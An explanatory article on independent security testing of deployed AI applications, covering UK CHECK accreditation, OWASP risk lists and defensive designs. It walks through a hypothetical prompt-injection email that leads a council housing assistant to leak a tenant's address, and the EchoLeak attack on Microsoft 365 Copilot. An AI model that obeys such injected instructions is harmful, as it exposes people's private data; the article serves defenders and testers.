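# Independent red-teaming and accredited security testing of deployed AI applications

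## What an independent security test of an AI application is

An independent security test of an AI application is an authorised attack on it by people who neither built it nor run it, meant to show the owner its weaknesses before a hostile outsider finds them. An AI application is a deployed product or service built around a language model (a program that produces text in response to text). The term includes the prompts, data sources, tools and other software around the model. Much of the procedure comes from testing ordinary computer systems. The UK government's guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, published in 2016 and last updated in October 2024, tells teams that build public services to have a third party test a service before it enters public trial or uses real user data.

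### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority for cyber security, defines a penetration test as a way of gaining assurance about an IT system by "attempting to breach some, or all, of that system's security" with an adversary's tools and techniques. The definition comes from *CHECK penetration testing*, the NCSC's page on the scheme under which approved firms test public-sector systems and critical national infrastructure. The page compares the test to a medical check-up that finds high blood pressure while there is still time to treat it. *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, an entry in Ministry of Testing's glossary for software testers, compares it to a financial audit, in which an outside auditor establishes whether the processes staff use to keep the books from day to day are good enough. On the audit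 view, a penetration test is a poor primary means of finding faults, and a long list of findings suggests that routine checks missed faults they should have caught. An organisation that has just deployed its first AI application may have no routine checks to audit, in which case its test will work more like the check-up.

A vulnerability scan is automated. The scanner probes a system, collects details such as the name and version of each piece of software, and compares them with a library of products known to have flaws. Scanners for web applications also send requests that should provoke a telling response where a weakness exists. According to the NCSC's *Vulnerability scanning tools and services*, these tools typically perform hundreds or even thousands of checks far faster than a person could, and organisations should scan their infrastructure at least once a month. The NCSC adds that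 scanning cannot match penetration testing in breadth or depth. Its value to human testers is that it clears away the easy findings first, and the Ministry of Justice's *Guidance on IT Health Checks* (2025) accordingly tells staff to finish scanning before an IT Health Check begins. (An IT Health Check, or ITHC, is the UK public sector's term for an independent technical security assessment of a system.)

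The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction between scanning and penetration testing. In text reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing*, NIST adds that a penetration test can establish how well a system resists adversaries within stated constraints of time, resources and skill. The result depends on those constraints. If a team fails to get in during a five-day test, that is evidence of how well the system resists that team over five days, but weaker evidence of how well it would resist a more patient attacker.

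NIST's glossary defines a red team as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation, to demonstrate the impact of a successful attack and show what works for the defenders in live operation. The red team picks an outcome that would harm the organisation and tries to bring it about, often while the defenders try to detect the attack. This differs from penetration testing, in which the tester looks for the exploitable weaknesses inside an agreed boundary.

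In AI, "red-teaming" has a looser meaning. NIST's entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* covers any structured effort to find an AI system's flaws, often under controlled conditions and together with AI developers. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a typical exercise in which testers receive a list of things the model must not do, then try one prompt after another until it does them. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop on AI testing acknowledged that no best practices existed for this work. CSET's earlier *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* reports some experts' view that attacking a model through prompts resembles stress-testing software more than traditional cyber red-teaming. A buyer who asks for "red-teaming" could therefore receive either a simulated intrusion into the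 whole organisation or a week of people typing prompts into a chatbot. For a deployed application, the useful sense is goal-driven adversarial testing of the whole product, which often includes attempts to make the model behave outside its intended use.

### The parts of an AI application

The central component of an AI application is the model, which the operator often rents from another company. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and the model receives along with each user's text. Retrieval is software that searches documents or databases and pastes the relevant passages into the model's input. Memory is stored notes from earlier exchanges that the application feeds back into later ones. Tools are functions the model can call, for example to look up a record or send a message. The application also includes ordinary software, such as login pages,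 databases, code that handles the model's output, and perhaps a filter that blocks unwanted requests or replies.

Charles Givre, a practitioner, argues that testers should treat this whole assembly as the target. In *How to Red Team an LLM-Powered Application*, he writes that a malicious input the model refuses in isolation can still succeed once the prompt, retrieved documents and tools share one context window (the text the model processes at one time). Similarly, CSET says that when an application exchanges data with a weather app or a search engine, testing the model alone will miss faults that arise from the exchange. Guidance from the software-security community now also extends beyond the model. The red-teaming guide that OWASP (2025) announced covers topics from model weaknesses to pitfalls in system integration, and OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists unauthorised tool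 use and persistent memory poisoning among its key threats.

Suppose a council runs a housing assistant. Tenants email about damp, broken boilers and rent. The assistant reads each email, searches the tenant's case file, books a repair if needed, and sends a reply. The model comes from a commercial supplier, and the council's digital team wrote the system prompt. Retrieval covers the case files, which contain addresses, arrears and some medical details. The assistant's memory is the notes it keeps on each tenancy, and its tools are the repairs calendar and the outgoing mailbox. Council staff monitor it through a web dashboard.

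A vulnerability scan of this system might find that the dashboard runs on an outdated web library. A penetration tester might log in with a junior officer's account and find that changing a number in the page address opens files the officer has no right to see. A red team might try to obtain the new address of a tenant who has moved to get away from someone, using every route the council has permitted. One route is prompt injection, in which the team sends an email containing text that the model treats as an instruction. A conventional scanner, which looks for known kinds of software flaw, would probably miss that email.

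### Three meanings of "certified"

Official language about qualified testers is imprecise. *Vulnerability and penetration testing* tells government teams to use "a CHECK certified team or staff accredited to equivalent CHECK levels", but elsewhere on the page the certified party is a company. Anyone who reads that an AI application has had "certified testing" needs to find out who or what was certified, because the three possibilities support very different conclusions.

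The certificate may belong to the testing firm, in which case it is more exactly called an accreditation, a body's formal finding that the firm and its methods meet a published standard. The NCSC assesses companies when they join its CHECK scheme and samples their work at random through the year (NCSC, *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide*, 2024). In August 2026 the industry body CREST launched an accreditation specifically for firms that test AI systems (Tarre, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, 2026).

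Accreditation may instead belong to a person. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every team leader and team member to hold a professional title in security testing from the UK Cyber Security Council. The title does not by itself establish that its holder has ever attacked a language model. The UK government's skill definition, *Penetration testing*, includes scoping an assessment, mapping an environment, exploiting publicly known vulnerabilities and reporting the results. Someone could do all of that well without knowing how to get past a system prompt. CREST's new standard also looks at practitioners' competence, according to IoT Insider, but the award goes to the firm, so a buyer who wants to know about the particular people on the job still has to ask.

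The third possibility is that someone has declared the application itself secure. A firm's accreditation, a tester's title and a test report are not declarations of this kind. CSET notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, so the result is a snapshot under specific conditions. The NCSC also warns buyers not to read CHECK membership as a guarantee that using a company will be free of security risk. In the invented example, the council could truthfully announce that an accredited firm had tested its housing assistant while the firm's report still listed an unfixed high-risk fault.

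### Independence

An independent tester should have had no part in building or fixing the system and should have no stake in the result. Under NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, independent assessors have no mutual or conflicting interest with the organisation they assess. They do not assess their own work, act as the organisation's managers or employees, or become advocates for it. For penetration testers, STIG Viewer's *Independent Penetration Testing Agent or Team* rules out actual and perceived conflicts of interest over the development, operation or management of the target.

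Testers can recommend repairs and still be independent if their advice is impartial. They routinely do so, and the CHECK standard requires them to offer a solution for each vulnerability without favouring any vendor's products. But a firm that builds the repair and then retests it is assessing its own work.

NIST's wording about employees does not rule out an in-house team, since the NIST text that Open Security Architecture reproduces allows both internal and external penetration testing. In-house testers are a problem when they belong to the chain of people who develop, operate or manage the system. The council's security department might be outside that chain, but the digital team that wrote the system prompt is part of it. *Vulnerability and penetration testing* says that a team's own tests cost less and can happen more often, and warns against relying solely on third parties. The UK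 housing ministry's *How to do penetration tests* allows a member of the ministry's security team to do the testing, depending on the requirements, if its Technical Design Authority agrees. When a small organisation has to rely on people inside the chain, NIST allows it to compensate by having independent experts carefully review and analyse the results.

The model's supplier knows the model best, but it would be judging its own product and has a commercial interest in a good result. Its choices also affect what a test can find. CSET notes that when AI companies organise red-teaming, their predictions about harm determine who joins the team and which scenarios it tries. The supplier's tests of the model also don't cover the council's case files, repairs calendar or mailbox.

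A state institute seems more independent because it sells no competing product and does not depend on the customer's fees, though it is less so when the application belongs to another part of the same state. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, has published a red-teaming guide that covers contracting a third party and the components other than the language model. But publishing guidance is not the same as testing a particular application, such as a council's email assistant.

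The remaining option is a hired firm, the usual choice for an ITHC. It normally had no hand in building the system, but the customer pays it and may hire it again, which gives it some reason to please the customer. NIST says a contractor may be sufficiently independent if, for example, the system's owners take no direct part in the contracting process or cannot influence the assessors' impartiality. For the housing assistant, this suggests that the council's audit or security department, rather than the housing team that launched the product, should hire the testers. A firm that wrote part of the assistant's software would be a bad choice no matter who hired it.

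In NIST's view, how much independence is enough depends on the risk. Independent testers also need skill. The UK Health Security Agency's *Penetration testing* asks for "qualified, independent testers", and a firm with no ties to the council but no experience of language models would not be qualified.

### The stages of an engagement

An engagement begins with choosing a tester. The council checks the firm's accreditation, the AI experience of the people it would send, and any connection with the assistant or its suppliers.

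The next step is to get permission. The council can authorise attacks on its own systems, but the model, the cloud servers and the mail service may belong to others. *Vulnerability and penetration testing* requires teams to get explicit consent from any third-party supplier whose software they want to include, and the Ministry of Justice reminds its staff that cloud hosts such as Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services have their own rules for testers.

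The two sides then agree in writing on the scope, which sets out the components, attackers, methods and dates the test covers and what it leaves out. In practice, agreeing the scope overlaps with getting permission, because a supplier can hardly consent to a test before it knows what the test will cover.

During the attack, the testers work through the agreed threats and stay in contact with the customer. The CHECK standard forbids deliberate damage and requires the testers to remove, as far as possible, whatever they created. In the housing assistant, that could mean false repair bookings and any text they planted in its memory, which would be easier to overlook than the bookings.

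The report explains what the testers did, what they found, how severe each weakness is and how easily an attacker could exploit it. It should give managers a summary in plain language and the technical team enough detail to plan repairs.

In a retest, the testers repeat the successful attacks after the repairs to see whether they still work. The CHECK standard doesn't include a retest, so the council would do well to write one into the contract. The NCSC's scanning guidance lists verifying fixes as a normal part of managing vulnerabilities. A retest of old findings is different from a new test of a changed system. The Ministry of Justice requires a new ITHC after major changes, including updates to a part of a system with significant security responsibility. Its guidance does not mention language models, but a new version of the model that decides which emails the housing assistant sends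 seems to fit that description.

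## How prompt injection widens what has to be tested

Despite the shared name, prompt injection in an AI application can't be fixed with the reliable remedy penetration testers have for injection flaws on websites. That remedy depends on the database keeping commands apart from data, which a language model can't do.

### Why SQL injection has a dependable fix

Programs use the language SQL to send commands to many databases. Suppose the council's dashboard has a search box for tenants' surnames. If the dashboard is badly written, it inserts whatever the officer types into the text of an SQL command and sends the result to the database. The database uses punctuation to separate the command from the surname, so an attacker who types the right punctuation can end the surname early and make the database run the rest of the input as a command. The attacker may then be able to read or change everything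 in the database through that one search box.

A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the command in advance with a placeholder for the surname, and the database settles the command's structure before it receives the surname. The database then treats the surname only as a value to look up, whatever punctuation it contains. This works without anyone having to recognise hostile input, so attackers gain nothing by rephrasing. The fix is also easy to check, since a tester who can read the code can search it for queries that still insert input directly into the command.

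### Why a language model has no equivalent

Developers of an AI application combine their own instructions with text from outside, and the model has no separate place to keep the outside text. It receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC post from December 2025, that current models therefore enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. If the system prompt tells the model to treat the email below only as data, that instruction is more text for the model to weigh against the email.

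In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in something the model will read on another person's behalf, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, adds that the text needs no special file format and may be invisible to human readers. A jailbreak, in which a user tries to get output that the operator meant to prevent, is often a direct injection.

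Developers can make injection less likely to succeed by training a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, running a classifier that looks for injected ones, or marking outside text so that the model can tell where it came from. Microsoft's marking technique, Spotlighting, puts random delimiters around the text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it. Microsoft classes both marking and classifiers as probabilistic defences, which lower the chance of a successful attack but may not stop every instance. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Parameterised queries are deterministic, but Microsoft describes deterministic detection of injected instructions as an open research problem. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak. Microsoft's public contest to attack prompt-injection defences drew more than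 800 participants and produced a dataset of over 370,000 prompts.

### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem in computer security, in which an attacker tricks a component with higher privileges into acting for them. A clerk with keys to the file room, for example, might fetch a file for a visitor because the request came on headed paper. The usual fix is to make the deputy check who is asking and whether that person has the right to ask. A language model can't make this check reliably because the council's instructions and the visitor's request arrive in the same stream of text, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, accept that some risk will remain, and consider whether a language model suits the job at all if they cannot tolerate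 that risk.

He writes only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as properly as SQL injection has been mitigated. His argument rests on how current models work, so it may not hold for a different kind of model. But evidence from a neighbouring field supports him. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that manipulated images still fool image-recognition systems after more than a decade of research. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents (applications in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools) can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

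David C's most useful advice for testing is that designers should estimate the damage by assuming the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. In the housing assistant, those tools are the case-file search, the repairs calendar and the outgoing mailbox.

### From one tenant's email to another tenant's file

Suppose a tenant wants to know where a former neighbour has moved. He emails the assistant about a broken boiler and includes text meant for the model. He is in a sense a user of the service, but the model meets his text in a document it has to process, so this is an indirect injection. (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not separate the two kinds.)

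The council's mail service receives the email. An ordinary spam filter probably wouldn't stop it here, since the message contains no malware. A classifier trained on injected instructions, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, would have a better chance.

The application's code then pastes the email into the prompt, below the council's instructions. The code could have marked the email as untrusted. It could also have kept the original text away from the model that can search files, and used a second model with no tools only to choose the type of fault from a fixed list.

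Next, the model requests the neighbour's case file from the retrieval software. This is the best place to stop the attack. The council built the search to run with the assistant's own access, which covers every tenancy. If the retrieval software instead limited each search to the tenancy registered to the sender's verified address, the search would find nothing, however persuasive the email was. David C passes on a general version of this rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

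Without the limit, the file enters the prompt, the model writes a reply containing the neighbour's new address, and the mail tool sends it. The code that handles the model's output could have checked the reply for another tenant's personal data. A rule about permitted recipients would not have helped, because the sender is entitled to an answer. The mail tool could have held the reply for an officer's approval, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions.

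An attacker would probably need several attempts to find wording that worked. David C therefore recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since a run of failed calls may reveal the attacker before one succeeds.

If the retrieval software had blocked the search, the model would still have followed the sender's instruction, but no data would have leaked. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as a leak or an action the user didn't intend. Testers should also record harmless injections, because they could become harmful once someone widens the assistant's access.

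### Designs that limit a manipulated model

The best answer to the NCSC's pessimism is to have the software around the model restrict what an attacker gains by confusing it, even if the model can still be confused. Limiting the search is a small example. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

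The strictest design is the action-selector, in which the model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the action's output. A housing assistant built this way could book a boiler inspection or forward an email to an officer, but it couldn't answer a question about the history of a damp problem. In the plan-then-execute design, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside content. Injected text in that content can't add a call, but it can change a call's contents, such as the body of an email. This would do little for the housing assistant, because the tenant's email is itself the request the model would plan from.

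Other designs isolate the reading of untrusted text. Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model that can return only something simple, such as yes or no. In the dual-LLM design, a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. A privileged model with tools never sees that text and passes along the quarantined model's results without reading them. In code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program for the task in advance. Context minimisation deletes the user's request from the prompt once the model has acted on it, so that the request can't influence the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action-selector and context minimisation for a customer-service chatbot, which is their closest case study to the housing assistant.

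CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known example of code-then-execute. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a layer of software around the model that checks each tool call according to where the data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a related Microsoft system that labels each piece of data with who may see it and whether an outsider could have tampered with it. In the housing assistant, the neighbour's file would carry a label naming its permitted readers, and a policy would block any email that sent its contents to anyone else.

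Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, such as banking, with injections planted in the data. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack and completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o. Practical attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off, so the guarantee depends on well-written policies.

Other researchers have found that this kind of security causes a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let some attacks through. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with its policy checks on finished 18 of 48 banking runs, and the paper's own design finished roughly twice as many. Both papers compare CaMeL with their own designs,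 and the *SecureClaw* comparison required changes to CaMeL's code, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, both sets of results show that strict policies can make many legitimate tasks impossible.

CaMeL also requires developers to document the structure of every tool's output in advance, because its model writes a program before seeing what any tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, treats this as a modest one-off job. It may take more work for a council whose case files consist largely of officers' free-text notes.

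An application can also get a perfect security score by doing very little. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a defence that allows the model only a preselected set of tools. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its banking tasks, against 86.6% with no defence. The paper's own defence stopped all but 0.5% of attacks while completing 79.7% of tasks, but the rule that checked where the agent was sending things had a gap. It looked for a field called "recipient", while the benchmark's email tool called it "recipients" and had further fields for copies. A tester could find a mistake like that by reading the rule, without writing any attack prompts.

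Results from one setting may not hold in another. When *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two such designs, one of them modelled on CaMeL, to command-line agents, neither clearly reduced the number of successful attacks, though the paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but only 53.4% of the more open-ended tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026), and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1.9% to 9.0%. A buyer should therefore ask for a test of the actual application, even if its design has done well on a benchmark.

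For a narrow service, the loss of usefulness seems bearable. The housing assistant could handle routine repairs from a fixed list and leave the rest to officers. A general office assistant would lose far more of the usefulness that makes it worth buying.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant of that general kind, built into Outlook, Teams and other office software. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that they could make it leak confidential data by sending a single email, a flaw that became known as EchoLeak. The victim did not have to click on anything. If they later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email while answering, information from their emails and files could travel to a server the attacker controlled. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past an injection classifier, a filter on links and a browser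 rule about permitted destinations.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 that required no action from customers. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence of malicious exploitation. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes strip certain links and images from incoming content and reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some contexts, though this makes Copilot somewhat less useful. These changes limit what reaches the model and what can leave, but they do not enable the model to tell instructions from data.

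Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its type in a production system, but it was real-world only in that the product was real, since there were no known victims. The technique was not very new either. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and blamed the combination of private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The housing assistant has all three. Microsoft's entry in the public vulnerability record, as reproduced by GCVE, classifies EchoLeak as injection, the same broad family as SQL injection, so a reader who knew only the label might expect the same kind of fix.

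### New attackers, targets and skills

A conventional test of the council's dashboard might consider two attackers, a stranger on the internet and a junior officer. A test of the assistant has to consider everyone who can write something the model reads, including tenants, a repair contractor whose notes end up in the case file, and a relative whose letter an officer scans. *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (David C, NCSC, August 2023) gives the hypothetical example of an attacker who hides instructions in the reference line of a bank transaction, which a customer's banking assistant later reads. Tool suppliers also belong on the list. Microsoft (2025) warns developers that a tool can change after a user has approved it.

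Prompt injection also adds to the targets that need testing. Testers should check whether an outsider can extract the system prompt, whether anything in it would help an attack, and whether text planted in one case file affects the assistant's answers about another. Memory takes longer to test because the harm may appear well after the attack. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance director whose assistant recommends a supplier because of a web page it summarised weeks earlier. A tester who sends one email and reads one reply would miss this, so the team has to check the assistant again in later sessions.

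For tools, the main check is whether the assistant has more permissions than it needs. Microsoft advises giving an agent as few privileges as possible and withdrawing them after each use. The systems that receive the assistant's output also need testing. In the EchoLeak attack, data leaked when the software displaying Copilot's answer tried to load an image.

Testing for prompt injection calls for people who are good at persuasion, though the official evidence for this is thin. In the 2023 post, David C wrote that testers "may need" techniques like those of social engineering (deceiving people into giving up access or information) to make models disregard their instructions, but he reported no tests. EchoLeak partly supports this, since the email had to read like ordinary business correspondence to get past the classifier. But the later stages depended on knowing how browsers and web services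 behave, so a team skilled only in persuasive writing could not have completed the attack.

### What the OWASP lists share

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes lists of the ten most serious risks for different kinds of software, and testers often use them as checklists. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (OWASP, 2025) covers websites. *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026) is the third version of the list for applications built on language models. The list for agents came out in December 2025, and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces it with EchoLeak as the example for its top risk. The table groups all thirty entries by kind of failure, with each entry's rank in brackets. The grouping is approximate because many categories overlap.

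| Kind of failure | Web applications (2025) | Language-model applications (2026) | Agentic applications (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input or output taken as a command | Injection (5) | Prompt injection (1); improper output handling (10) | Agent goal hijack (1); unexpected code execution (5) |
| Too much access, or false identity | Broken access control (1); authentication failures (7) | Excessive agency (3) | Tool misuse (2); identity and privilege abuse (3); insecure inter-agent communication (7) |
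| Exposed information | Cryptographic failures (4) | Sensitive information disclosure (2); hidden context exposure (8) | |
| Untrustworthy components | Software supply chain failures (3); software or data integrity failures (8) | Supply chain (4) | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (4) |
| Corrupted knowledge or memory | | Data and model poisoning (5); vector and embedding weaknesses (9) | Memory and context poisoning (6) |
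| Poor design, set-up or handling of faults | Security misconfiguration (2); insecure design (6); logging and alerting failures (9); mishandling of exceptional conditions (10) | Unbounded consumption (6) | Cascading failures (8) |
| Misleading output or unwanted behaviour | | Misinformation (7) | Human-agent trust exploitation (9); rogue agents (10) |

The whole web list still applies to an AI application, and some of the newer entries describe familiar flaws in a new setting. For example, improper output handling includes software putting a model's reply into a database command, which a parameterised query still fixes. The assistant's over-broad search is a failure of access control, the top risk on the web list, but an attacker can now exploit it without an account by writing to a model that has one.

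Other entries, such as misinformation, would surprise a traditional penetration tester. Misinformation needs no attacker, and testers of conventional software don't usually report a wrong answer as a security finding. But an agent that acts on a wrong answer can do serious damage. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's review of the new list, practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident record.

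That record contains 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and counts for a quarter of each ranking, while the vote counts for the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent it, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but attackers may also have easier methods, or victims may not notice the attack, as someone whose data was stolen through EchoLeak would not have.

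The evidence on excessive agency is clearer. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sponsors the project, says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but starting with what the assistant has permission to do is sound advice for a council that can afford only a few days of testing.

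## Whether government-backed testing schemes cover AI applications

A council that wants an outside test of its AI housing assistant would probably look first at CHECK, the NCSC's scheme for testing public-sector systems. A CHECK firm may test an AI application, but neither its membership nor its testers' professional titles show that they know how to test one. The scheme doesn't certify applications of any kind.

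### What a firm needs to join CHECK

The entry requirements for the NCSC's CHECK scheme concern penetration testing in general. *Becoming a CHECK Provider*, a guide from The Cyber Scheme, one of the two bodies that examine UK security testers, lists at least one qualified team leader and two recent penetration test reports by a proposed leader. The list doesn't require either report to cover an AI application, so a firm could apply with two tests of office networks.

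The firm must also hold Cyber Essentials Plus, a government-backed certificate of basic cyber security, for every system it uses to store or process information about its customers' tests. This matters to the council because testers who get into the case files will see tenants' addresses and medical details, but the certificate does not show whether they can get in.

Under the NCSC's scheme standard, each firm also names people who are accountable for the work. A Service Owner is responsible for the service as a whole and for the firm's compliance. A Technical Lead is responsible for the quality of the tests and reports, and makes sure that every tester has a training plan. A Primary Team Leader is responsible for each test and must be reachable throughout it. A buyer with an AI application would probably learn most from the Technical Lead, who should know whether any staff have trained in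 attacking language models. The standard doesn't require such training, and although team leaders must attend at least two NCSC masterclasses or events a year, it doesn't specify the subjects.

Members' contracts with customers must also allow them to pass their reports to the NCSC, and members submit reports on all systems below the SECRET classification through a secure portal. The NCSC uses these reports to check the quality of members' work and to look for weaknesses that recur across the public sector. It may therefore already hold good evidence of how well CHECK firms test language models. The council can't consult that evidence, because the NCSC shares the results of its quality checks only with the firm concerned.

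In December 2024 the NCSC added advice to its buyer's guide for buyers with specialist or bespoke technologies. The advice is relevant to AI applications, although its example is operational technology (systems that control physical equipment). The NCSC states that it has not assessed any CHECK firm's ability to research and analyse such technologies. It advises buyers to verify suppliers' claims about their experience and to consider getting help from the vendor or another specialist.

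The guide doesn't mention AI, and it is debatable whether the housing assistant counts as specialist or bespoke. Thousands of other organisations may use the same commercial model, but only this council connects it to the council's own case files, repairs calendar and mailbox. The reason for the warning seems to apply either way, since the NCSC doesn't assess a firm's skill with language models or factory controls.

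### What the CHECK standard requires of a test

Version 1.1 of the standard dates from November 2024. The NCSC plans to review the standard every autumn and publish the following February, so a later edition may be in force. *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* (Cradduck, 2025), an article for the testing firm Pen Test Partners, describes a rule that samples of a large estate must cover at least ten per cent of it. Version 1.1 sets no minimum percentage and requires only that sampling suit the system and the importance of its parts. The rule could come from a newer edition, or from the scheme's Working Practices document, which firms must also follow. A buyer should ask which edition the firm works to.

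The ten per cent rule would make little difference to the housing assistant in any case. Testing a tenth of the machines makes sense for a thousand similar laptops, because a flaw found in one probably exists in many others. But the assistant has a single model, and testing a tenth of the servers around it would reveal very little about how that model responds to a hostile email.

Version 1.1 of the standard has no section on AI, but one clause can cover AI applications. The NCSC requires a test team to have the "appropriate mix of expertise for the component technologies of the target system". The housing assistant's component technologies include a language model, so on a natural reading, a firm that sent three network specialists would be in breach. But the firm chooses the team, and the standard includes no method for checking that the mix is right.

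A CHECK team must also test for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within the agreed scope. This wording is the best argument that the standard already requires tests for prompt injection in an application like the council's, because a firm would struggle to claim that prompt injection isn't obvious. OWASP ranks it first among the risks to language-model applications, and the NCSC published a warning about it in August 2023, before either version of the current standard came out.

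But the obligation covers only what is in the scope. The firm and the customer have to identify the system's components and the threats to it before the test begins, and a careful firm would ask about the model then. If nobody asks, and the scope describes the assistant as a web dashboard with some email handling, the team could plausibly claim to have met the standard without sending any hostile emails.

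The NCSC illustrates the requirement with two lists of minimum tests. Annex A covers infrastructure and includes mapping the network, finding open ports, identifying the services running on them and exploiting any weaknesses. Annex B covers web applications, the category that fits the housing assistant best. The table below shows how Annex B's main requirements apply to the assistant.

| Annex B requirement | What it would cover in the housing assistant | What it could leave untested |
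| --- | --- | --- |
| List every accessible endpoint (an address where the software accepts requests) | The dashboard's pages and its links to the repairs calendar | Emails, letters and case notes, through which text also reaches the model |
| Assess vulnerabilities | An outdated web library | A system prompt that the model readily disregards |
| Evaluate OWASP's ten web risks | Officers opening files they have no right to see | The risks on OWASP's separate lists for language models and agents |
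| Exploit vulnerabilities | Copying a tenant's file through an officer's account | Getting the same file by emailing the assistant |
| Carry out post-exploitation activity, such as keeping access and removing data | Leaving a hidden account on the server | Leaving instructions in the assistant's memory |
| Test with different user roles | Junior officers, senior officers and administrators | Tenants, contractors and relatives, who have no account but write text that the model reads |

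Annex B also requires tests for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in someone else's browser. For example, an attacker could email the assistant a message containing code that runs when an officer opens it in the dashboard, if the dashboard doesn't neutralise the code first. A CHECK team has to look for this kind of flaw. Annex B doesn't require the team to test an email that asks the model to look up another tenancy, though such an email arrives by the same route and could do as much harm.

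A team that follows the annex may still find the weakness that makes the second email dangerous. Under the standard, testers should pay particular attention to excessive privileges when they examine the operating system beneath an application. A tester used to doing this might well notice that the assistant's search covers every tenancy and recommend narrowing it. As the earlier example of the neighbour's address showed, that change would stop the leak, the worst consequence of prompt injection, even if the model remained easy to fool and the tester never attempted an injection.

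Two rules in Annex A would carry over well to AI applications. The first requires the team to try variants of each mode of attack, such as a representative selection of weak passwords. For prompt injection, the team would try many differently worded emails, though a representative selection is harder to choose because there is no settled list of common ones. The second allows firms to use automated tools, but relying heavily on their output without enough interpretation does not meet CHECK standards. By the same reasoning, a firm that ran a ready-made library of attack prompts against the assistant and handed over the scores would not have done a CHECK-quality test.

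The lack of an AI list probably wasn't a decision to exclude AI, since the standard has no separate lists for mobile apps or cloud services either. It mentions a language model only in two footnotes, where the NCSC acknowledges basing its definitions of terms such as port scanning on text generated with a model from Perplexity.

An AI list would also be hard to write because testers haven't yet agreed on their methods. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a survey of 50 AI security providers, run from November 2025 to January 2026. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports that the providers mentioned penetration testing more often than any other service, sometimes in forms specific to AI, such as adversarial testing of a model's behaviour. Many used evaluation methods they had developed themselves. The report concludes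 that there is less agreement on method in secure AI development than in ordinary software security, and it describes services for deployed systems as even more fragmented.

Smaller providers typically offered only one or two AI services, most often penetration testing, and showed limited evidence of more specialised ones. The survey's sample was not statistically representative, and because providers described their own work, the results may overstate their capabilities. The findings give buyers some reason to doubt that "AI penetration testing" means the same thing at every firm.

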